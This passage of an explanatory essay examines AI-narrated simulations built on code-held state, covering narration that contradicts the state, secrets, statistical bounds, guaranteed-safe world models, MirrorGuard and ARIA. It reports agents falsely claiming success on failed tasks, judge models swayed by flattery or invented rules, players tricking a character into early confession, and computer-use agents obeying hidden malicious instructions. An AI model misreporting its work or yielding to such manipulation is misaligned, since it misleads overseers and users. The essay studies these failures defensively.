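A stricter rule prevents this. Generated operations may not create variables and, like a confined program, may change *s*, *g*, *d* and *k* only by calling the original operations. The existing proofs still hold, but the patient can no longer borrow pills except in the narration.

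If generated operations may change the variables directly, the check also has to cover rules about steps. An operation called "pick the lock" could lower *s* and raise *g* and *d* correctly while the patient holds the key. It would need the test *d* < 2 to preserve the invariant, but the invariant doesn't mention the key, so code has to test separately that *s* never falls unless the nurse holds the key.

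The proof that a game has no dead ends can also still hold when new operations are added. The solver in Xen's mansion wins from every valid state, so an operation that always leads from one valid state to another can't trap the player. But Zhou and colleagues' engine can also add preconditions to existing actions. A new precondition can't break an invariant such as *d* ≤ 2, but it may block a move the solver uses, so the designer would have to rerun the solver's part of the proof.

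### How often the text contradicts the state

False narration can also affect what other characters do. Suppose a doctor, played by another model, reads that the patient took a third tablet, an action the code had rejected, and withholds the patient's dose the next morning. The invariants still hold, but the doctor has acted on an event that never occurred in the symbolic state.

Researchers have measured little of this. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on game characters that run on language models. In 69% of the papers, the designers grounded the output in the game state, but few papers quantified hallucination or long-term consistency. The available figures come from different settings and measure different things.

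In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had six models narrate 100 interactive stories based on films. Another model acted as a player who tried to skip or undo parts of the plot. After each reply, a separate model checked the text against a running list of established facts, such as which character was standing on a bridge. A session ended at the first confirmed conflict.

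Contradictions of an established fact occurred in 40% of sessions with GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, and in 68% with Qwen3-235B. Sessions varied greatly in length, so a rate per turn is more informative. Dividing by the average session length gives about one factual contradiction every 82 turns for GPT-5.2 and one every 4 turns for Kimi K2.5.

Difficult players account for part of this. With GPT-4o-mini as the narrator, the share of sessions with a factual contradiction fell only from 60% to 56% when the player was cooperative. But the cooperative sessions lasted twice as long, so the rate per turn more than halved.

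A model compiled the list of facts from the earlier narration, so these figures measure whether a narrator contradicts its own story. The list seems fairly accurate, as experts disputed only four of the 100 results they reviewed. A hybrid simulator should do better if it gives the narrator the true state each turn.

Rahmati and Zhao's detective game is closer to a hybrid simulator. For each question, one model picks a clue that the player has unlocked, or none. A second model speaks as the character Gale and works the clue into the reply. A third checks whether the reply conveyed the clue, and if it did, code marks the clue as revealed. The comparison version used a single model with a prompt covering the whole case. Both versions ran on Llama 3.1 70B, and the 33 participants played each for 20 minutes.

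The study counted replies that broke the logic of the case, such as an invented alibi that the player couldn't check, but not harmless additions like hobbies. The rate was 17.8% with the single model and 6.3% with the structured version. The structured version also had a visual board of clues, which may have led players to ask more predictable questions, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the stored state.

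The structured version made one type of error more often. By my reading of the percentages, Gale accepted a player's false premise seven times, compared with twice in the single-model version. In one of the seven, the player claimed to be Rachel, the kidnapped woman, and Gale answered that she was standing right in front of him.

Text can also be wrong about whether an action succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the claims of customer-service agents with the records they were supposed to change. In two areas of a benchmark, the agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the tasks they had failed. In a third area, telecom support, they did so in only 3%. In the clinic, the same error would be a nurse saying "there you go" after the code has refused the dose.

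Players notice such mismatches. Six of the nine people who tried Berlaimont and colleagues' Dungeons & Dragons game answered "rather yes" when asked whether the narration failed to match the map. The game used 2024 models, and most of the other figures also come from models that have since been surpassed. Current models probably contradict the state less often, but none of these studies suggests that the rate is zero.

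### Keeping the text accurate

The main remedies differ in what code can guarantee:

| Remedy | What code guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put the state in the prompt | The model receives the true values | The model may still ignore or misread them |
| Let code fill in values | The inserted value is the stored one | The words around it can still be false |
| Use text written in advance | Players read what an author wrote for that outcome | Repetitive prose, and only for foreseen outcomes |
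| Have a second model check the text | Nothing about accuracy | Another model call, plus false alarms |

Putting the state in the prompt is the easiest first step and probably the most useful. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with AI agents in which one model plans and another acts. With reliable facts about the state, the two models disagreed less about the situation and succeeded more often. Facts relevant to the task helped more than statements in the same format with random values, so the improvement came from the information rather than the format.

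Putting the symbolic state in the prompt doesn't always keep the narration consistent with it. When Kim and colleagues included a merchant's stock in the prompt, 4% to 5% of the merchant's trading replies still listed at least one item that wasn't for sale.

A character can also look up the state when needed. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Advani used, has models play customers. Airline and retail customers have only written instructions, and they made mistakes in 47% and 40% of conversations, respectively. Telecom customers can inspect and operate a simulated phone whose state is held in code, and they made mistakes in 16%. The tasks differ too, so the phone may not explain the whole gap. The phone might also help explain why agents so rarely falsely claimed success in telecom, since the customer can check whether it works.

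Letting code fill in values gives a real but narrow guarantee. In Kim and colleagues' shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated the right total price in 79.7% of its first offers. When it instead wrote a placeholder, which code replaced with the calculated total, accuracy rose to 100%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 100% without the placeholder, but took about 28 seconds per reply instead of 2.

"Right" here means that the total matched the items in the model's list. If the model recorded the order incorrectly, the code would still add up the wrong items correctly. Similarly, the clinic's code could fill in the number in "You've had 2 tablets today", but the model could continue with "and here's one more". To rule that out, an author has to write the whole sentence. Rahmati and Zhao do this at the most important moments of their game, when the player exposes a contradiction and Gale concedes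 in a prewritten scene.

A second model can check any free text, but the evidence is discouraging. Advani tested five models as judges, with five kinds of prompt, on detecting false claims of success, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, because the judges relied on confident closing language instead of verified changes. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

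A checker's task is easier in a hybrid simulator, because code can give it the committed state to compare with the text. But the checker may also read text that a player wrote to influence it. Berlaimont and colleagues tested their judge model with 11 tactics, including begging, flattery, citing invented rules and inserting a field that marked the action as valid. The judge usually rejected these attempts, but Llama 3.3 accepted them much more often than Gemma 2, a far smaller model. Checking also takes time, and the systems Mian and colleagues reviewed already took 2.6 to 15 seconds to respond.

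None of these remedies makes free narration reliably true, but a designer can stop false narration from spreading. The code commits the outcome first, then sends it directly to the other characters without the narrator's prose. The doctor would receive "dose refused, 2 given today" whatever the patient had read. The drawback is that characters can't react to details that exist only in the prose, such as the nurse's hesitation. If the code also passes on what characters say, the doctor may believe a false claim but will also have the true count.

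### Secrets

Suppose the clinic also stores the patient's diagnosis, *X*, and a visitor who must not learn it talks to the nurse. A rule that the nurse never says the word "diabetes" is an ordinary safety property, and code can enforce it with a filter. But the nurse could still hint at the diagnosis by saying that the patient has to watch her sugar. The filter would also block a leaflet about diabetes that the nurse recites to every visitor, even though hearing it would teach the visitor nothing about this patient.

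A reply reveals *X* if the nurse would have said something else had *X* been different. We have to compare two runs to determine this. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) calls the absence of any such influence *noninterference*. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives the general theory. An ordinary property is true or false of a single run, while a *hyperproperty* is true or false of a set of runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty that a pair of finite runs can refute.

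For the clinic, let *u* be everything the visitor types and *r* the random numbers used to sample the model's replies. Noninterference requires that for any two diagnoses *x* and *x′*,

Out(*x*, *u*, *r*) = Out(*x′*, *u*, *r*)

where Out is everything the visitor reads. Code can guarantee this by withholding *X* from the model that speaks to the visitor. The proof compares two runs that differ only in *X*:

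1. Code builds the model's prompt from a part of the state, *L*, that is the same in both runs at the start.
2. The same prompt and the same random numbers produce the same reply.
3. The reply and the visitor's next message change *L* in the same way in both runs, so the next prompt is the same too.

By induction, the two conversations are identical. The proof holds for any model, even a verbose or easily fooled one, as long as its replies depend only on the prompt and the random numbers. A model service whose replies also depend on earlier calls would violate this condition.

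The difficult part is making sure that *X* affects nothing else in *L*. If another model has read the diagnosis and summarizes the day for the nurse's prompt, the summary can reveal the diagnosis. The cabinet count can too, if only diabetic patients receive these tablets and the visitor can ask how many are left. The designer has to trace every value that enters the prompt back to its sources, and consider error messages and delays.

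Even then, the model may reveal the secret by guessing it. If a murder mystery copies the plot of a famous novel, the model may name the murderer from its training data. It would give the same name whichever one the game had stored, so it would ruin the mystery without violating noninterference, which requires only that the stored secret not influence the text.

Strict noninterference would also make a detective game impossible to win, because the player is supposed to learn the secret eventually. The usual solution is *declassification*, a rule for when code may release the secret. Rahmati and Zhao's game releases clues one at a time and locks Gale's confession until the player has completed four phases. In the single-model version, 10 of the 33 players got a confession early, but nobody did in the structured version. One of the 10 made up a GPS tracker, and another pretended to be Gale's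 lawyer and advised him to confess.

That is good evidence that the lock works, although nobody opened it legitimately either. No player found more than three contradictions in the 20 minutes, so we don't know how many would have earned the confession with more time. A guarantee would require more checks. The model that picks the clue can see clues the player hasn't found, so code should accept only the number of a currently available clue and pass on nothing else. The speaking model's character description also must not contain hints about the crime.

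Withholding information makes characters less capable. A nurse who doesn't know the diagnosis can't answer the patient's questions about it, so the designer may need separate prompts for the patient and the visitor, with no shared memory. Releasing information on a schedule can also be awkward. The most common complaint about the structured detective game was that Gale volunteered clues unnaturally, because the speaking model had to fit in whatever clue it received.

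### What statistical bounds can add

We can still estimate how often the model deceives, gives bad advice or narrates falsely. Moon and Varshney describe several tools for this. One, C³LLM, puts confidence intervals on the risk that a multi-turn conversation goes wrong. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates the range of failure rates compatible with the number of failures in a test.

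If *n* independent test conversations contain no failures, the method gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the nurse deceives nobody in 1,000 test conversations, we can be 95% confident that the rate of deception is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one deception in the next 200 conversations is about 45%. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 1%, the designer would need about 60,000 test conversations without a deception.

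Another tool, BEAVER, calculates bounds on the probability that a model's text satisfies a constraint, with no sampling error. It handles constraints that, once broken, stay broken however the text continues, such as "contains no personal information". The bounds are certain, but the forbidden text may still appear because they only limit its probability.

Statistical bounds also depend on conditions that the proof of *d* ≤ 2 doesn't need. The test conversations have to resemble the real ones, and a random sample doesn't represent a patient who finds a weak spot and returns to it every day. The model has to stay the same, so each update requires new tests. The grader also has to recognize every failure. If the grader is a model that misses half of the deceptions, the true rate could be twice the reported limit.

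The two kinds of guarantee work well together. If code rules out a third dose and testing puts deception below 0.3% of conversations, then the chance that a conversation contains either is also below 0.3%, with the same confidence and under the same conditions. The designer can therefore spend the whole testing budget on the text.

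## Whether a proof about a simulated world says anything about the real one

So far the clinic has existed only in code, so the code's record of doses was complete. Now suppose a hospital wants an AI system to run a real medicine cabinet, and its engineers use the simulated clinic to argue that this is safe. The proof that *d* never exceeds 2 is still correct, but a real patient could also get medicine from their own bag, a relative or a nearby pharmacy.

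### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to extend proofs to the real world. *Guaranteed safe AI* is their name for systems that come with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or at least a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. (They use "safety" for any important requirement, so it covers more than the safety properties defined earlier.)

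Without a world model, we can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, for example that the cabinet rejects a third request. Whether the patient comes to harm depends on what happens after the cabinet responds, and we need a world model to connect that response to the outcome.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should be an over-approximation of the real world. If *R* is the set of event sequences that can really happen and *W* is the set that the model allows, the argument is short:

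*R* ⊆ *W*, and nothing in *W* violates the specification, so nothing in *R* does.

The verifier establishes the second premise, but the first is a claim about the world. It corresponds to the step condition in a refinement proof. We can check that condition by reading code because the real system in a refinement proof is a program, but a hospital has no code to read.

A hybrid simulator can't be the verifier, because running it only produces examples. It can supply the terms used in the specification, since a condition such as *d* ≤ 2 has meaning only if *d* is defined. The main question is whether it can be the world model.

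### A test bed gives samples, but a proof needs bounds

Engineers can use the simulated clinic in two ways. As a test bed, it produces samples of behaviour. They connect the AI system to 1,000 simulated patients, watch what it does and fix whatever goes wrong. As a world model for a proof, it has to bound behaviour, so that nothing a real patient does falls outside it. The same flaw in the simulator has different consequences in the two cases:

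| Flaw in the simulator | As a test bed | As a world model for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| It omits something real people do | Some failures go unnoticed | The conclusion may be false in the real clinic |
| It includes something real people never do | Engineers investigate some false alarms | The conclusion is still true, but the proof may fail or require needless restrictions |

A simulated patient can be far-fetched and still expose a real bug, such as an AI system miscounting doses after midnight. But failure rates measured in simulation apply to real use only if the simulated patients resemble real ones. This resemblance needs checking, because the models that played customers in *τ²-Bench* often made mistakes.

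### The patient who brings tablets from home

Let *h* be the number of tablets from home that the patient swallows in a day, and let *t* = *d* + *h* be the day's total. A tablet from home does the same harm as one from the cabinet, so the hospital's real specification is *t* ≤ 2.

We could assume nothing about the patient, just as the earlier proofs assumed nothing about the language model. Then *h* can be any whole number. A patient with three tablets at home exceeds the limit even if the cabinet never opens, so no program for the cabinet can satisfy the specification.

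The other option is to let a language model play the patient and treat only what it generates as possible. Suppose the engineers simulate 10,000 days and the patient never brings a tablet from home, perhaps because the prompt doesn't mention a home. They can then prove *t* ≤ 2 for those days, but the proof doesn't cover a real patient who does bring one.

Proving a result for everything the language model could generate doesn't help either. A model that samples its output gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so the proof would have to cover nearly every patient anyone could describe, which again amounts to assuming nothing.

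Both options appear on the six-level scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use to rank world models by the safety they would provide if they worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect, like the language-model patient, is at level 1. At level 5 there is no world model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 3 covers causal models that human experts have audited, and level 4 covers models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics.

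The hospital could also settle for a weaker specification, that the cabinet never releases a third dose in one day. This specification doesn't mention *h*, so the proof holds whatever the patient does. It still assumes that the real cabinet's lock holds, that each release is a single tablet, and that nobody resets the clock. Engineers can inspect a lock, so these assumptions are much easier to defend than any about the patient.

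### The cost of allowing for more

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a compromise for modelling people, in which the world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person but not their probabilities. The verifier has to check every behaviour in the set. In the clinic, the set could be "the patient takes at most *m* tablets of their own per day". If the cabinet's daily limit is *L*, the highest possible daily total is *L* + *m*, so the proof succeeds only if *L* ≤ 2 − *m*.

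| Tablets from home that the model allows (*m*) | Highest cabinet limit that can be proved safe (*L*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 or more | none |

Over-approximation limits how much a provably safe clinic can dispense. With *m* = 1, every patient gets at most half the permitted pain relief because a few might have a tablet at home. With *m* = 2, we can prove a clinic safe only if it never dispenses anything.

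No precondition on dispense can solve this problem, even one that checks how many tablets the patient has already taken and requires the total to be below 2. A patient can take two doses at the clinic and a third in bed that night, after dispense has already run.

Alternatively, the hospital can make the assumption true. If nurses lock away patients' own tablets on admission and patients stay on the ward, *m* = 0 is reasonable and the limit of two holds again. The proof then depends on nurses searching bags thoroughly. Hand-written world models often depend on this kind of control. Dalrymple and colleagues give aircraft and self-driving cars as examples in which engineers know or control the operating environment well enough to write the model themselves.

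A guarantee can also allow for the model being wrong occasionally. Suppose we have proved the specification relative to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

Suppose the model assumes *m* = 0, and the patient takes a tablet of their own on at most 1 day in 1,000. Then the limit holds for 30 days with probability at least 0.999³⁰, or about 97%, and for a year with probability at least 69%. The 1-in-1,000 figure has to hold whatever happened on earlier days, which is a strong condition, because a patient who found an old packet yesterday is more likely to take a tablet from it today. The figure also has to come from real patients, since the question is how far they depart from the simulation.

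### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI start from the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Passing many tests is weak evidence of safety when other people or AI systems are actively looking for a failure.

They also have a good precedent in bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers didn't have to predict every cart and lorry. They designed for heavier loads than they expected, which is an over-approximation. (Better materials presumably helped too, and 0.4% is a low failure rate rather than a proof of safety.)

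Sceptics reply that models of physical systems give estimates, and that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't injure anyone, even though such a proof would be very valuable. Biology makes the problem much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a medical agent whose world model describes the human body, and a system that screens DNA sequences and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a proposal of this kind would need scientific advances comparable to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One leading cell simulation, published in 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell chosen for its simplicity.

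Even with perfect laws of physics, a prediction needs a starting state. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. They would infer those facts from data and allow for the uncertainty.

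Side effects are a problem even without biology. We can prove that a program never crashes. But we would need a model of every other computer on the internet, including bugs that nobody has found yet, to prove that the program never damages any of them. It might trigger such a bug through a series of ordinary requests.

These objections are very strong against a world model that has to predict a body or a mind, but much weaker against one that only has to bound what people do to a machine. The proof about the cabinet holds whichever buttons the patient presses, in any order, so it doesn't require a model of the patient's brain. The objections become strong again when the specification concerns the patient's health, because a loose bound on what people do would then forbid the machine from doing almost anything, and a tight one would require science we don't have.

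Proponents have two further replies. The first is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. I think this is weaker than it looks, because carrying out a plan takes a less complete model than proving a bound. A burglar needs only one open window and can try the next if the first is locked, but the person securing the house has to know about all of them.

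The second reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is right, and it is an advantage because a regulator can read "patients take no tablets of their own" and object to it. But the approaches don't all need the same assumptions. A trial in a real hospital doesn't need a model of patients, since real patients take part. It relies instead on the assumption that future patients will resemble those in the trial, which is also risky.

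Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup if events contradict the world model. If a blood test suggests three doses when *d* is 2, the hospital can suspend dispensing and correct the model. This limits the damage from a wrong assumption but doesn't prevent that patient's third dose.

The language-model layer can also show that *W* is too small, though it can't prove that *W* is large enough. If a simulated patient borrows a tablet from a visitor, and the engineers agree that a real patient might do the same, they have found a behaviour that the world model omitted.

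### Training in a simulated computer, testing on a real one

Experiments can partly answer whether lessons from a hybrid simulator carry over to real systems. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MirrorGuard* for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent might delete the wrong files or obey a malicious instruction hidden in an image. Training a defence on a real computer would mean letting the agent make these mistakes thousands of times, so the researchers built MirrorWorld, a simulated computer that consists only of text.

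MirrorWorld keeps its state in typed records, which include a tree of files and a list of open windows, only one of them active. Each step works like this:

1. The agent reads a description of the active window, writes a thought about what to do and chooses an action.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, decides what the action does and updates the records.
3. Code turns the new records into the next description by listing the elements of the active window.

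This reverses the clinic's division of labour: a model computes the change and code narrates it. The description therefore always matches the state, which the clinic can't guarantee, but the state itself may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that a file in MirrorWorld persists until something explicitly deletes it. Typed records make this more likely, but types can only ensure that a file's entry has the right form, not that the model was right to remove it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the models that usually got such updates wrong.

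Such errors would invalidate a proof, but a training set can still be useful with some of them. The researchers generated 1,288 risky tasks and had an agent attempt them in MirrorWorld. A model then judged each of the agent's thoughts and rewrote the unsafe ones, for example by adding a step to check a folder before publishing it. The data set contained 14,849 corrected thoughts and 9,534 safe ones.

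The researchers used this data to train a separate model, MirrorGuard, and left the agents unchanged. MirrorGuard is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can process images. It takes the real screen and the agent's thought as input and rewrites the thought if necessary. The agent then acts on the new version. The table shows how often, in percent, six agents behaved unsafely on two benchmarks that use real software.

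| Agent | OS-Harm, alone | OS-Harm, with MirrorGuard | RiOSWorld, alone | RiOSWorld, with MirrorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.5 | 2.7 | 62.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.9 | 0.9 | 63.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9 | 2.9 | 59.3 | 6.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.5 | 0.0 | 47.2 | 14.5 |
| GUI-Owl | 30.0 | 6.4 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| UI-TARS-V1.5 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 66.5 | 13.0 |

These large improvements are more impressive because MirrorGuard's training data contained no screenshots and no tasks from either benchmark. On 39 harmless tasks, it wrongly intervened in about 5% of cases on average, so it wasn't just refusing everything. GuardAgent, an earlier defence that blocks suspicious actions, wrongly intervened in 22%. We don't know how many harmless tasks the agents completed, because the researchers didn't use completion as a measure. Agents of this kind rarely finish such tasks even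 without a defence.

Storing the state seems to have helped. The researchers trained another version on stories of computer use that DeepSeek wrote without the simulator. On three kinds of risk, agents with that version behaved unsafely in 76% to 83% of cases on average, compared with 16% to 20% for agents with MirrorGuard. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the typed records, because the simulator also had an agent act and respond one step at a time.

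The transfer was weakest where safety depended on the details of the real computer. When agents had to upload code to GitHub without leaking private files, 41% of runs were unsafe even with MirrorGuard. The researchers also left out RiOSWorld's two phishing categories. In one, only the web address revealed that a copied site was fake, and the other used a live Gmail account they couldn't reset reliably. These are reasonable grounds for exclusion, but the results don't cover phishing, a common real danger. The benchmark attacks were also staged, so the experiment shows transfer from simulated to real software, but not to real attackers.

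For the hospital, the result supports using a simulator to train a dispensing system, but not to prove the real system safe. Training in an imperfect simulated clinic could well make the real system safer, and trials could measure by how much. But a measured improvement doesn't guarantee a limit on unsafe behavior. UI-TARS still behaved unsafely in 13% of RiOSWorld runs.

### ARIA moves from physical systems to software

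The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme based on the guaranteed-safe idea. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

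In November 2025 the programme dropped its machine-learning track. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the track's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a planned funding round for *cyber-physical* systems, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

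ARIA attributed this to the speed of AI progress and the open availability of powerful AI with dangerous uses, which made secure software urgent. It did not cite a failure of world models of physical systems. Dalrymple added that results come sooner in information technology. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also considers an international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

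Physical systems are a later goal. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes theory teams whose work should eventually make it possible to "soundly over approximate" many application domains. But the programme ends in late 2027, so strong evidence from physical systems may not arrive by then.

Software is a sensible place to start because its world model can be nearly exact. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered only the software, not the helicopter's flight. For scientific subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A proof could then show that an epidemic model doesn't contradict itself, but not that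 people will behave as it assumes.

### Cheaper proofs and the price of a world model

Formal proof used to take so much work that few projects could use it. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. This changed quickly in 2026. Besides the proofs for Moon and Varshney's agent framework, AI systems produced very large machine-checked proofs in pure mathematics. Proving the clinic's invariants is now trivial by comparison.

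One reason for the progress is that a proof checker gives fast, reliable feedback. An AI system can submit a thousand proofs, learn from each rejection and keep the one that passes. Dalrymple points out that a checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case.

No automatic checker can confirm that a world model matches the real world. An AI system could write a thousand models of a patient overnight, and a compiler could confirm that they all run, but only data from real patients can show which ones leave something out. AI can still help with the writing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as readable programs that experts can audit, and they identify predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties.

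Much of the knowledge also has to come from people. One of ARIA's teams, led by the start-up HASH, is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, and it interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. AI could conduct or summarize such interviews, but people would still have to supply the facts, such as what happens when a delivery is late.

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The safety clause about an empty list in Moon and Varshney's experiment was an early example of what auditors need to catch. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that would show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

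Some assumptions can only be tested by collecting data over time, however fast the proof is. To be 95% confident that patients take their own tablets on fewer than 1 day in 1,000, the hospital would have to observe about 3,000 patient-days with no cases, using a reliable method of detection. This would take a month on a ward with 100 patients. If the hospital then starts admitting a different kind of patient, or lets patients go home at weekends, it has to collect the data again.
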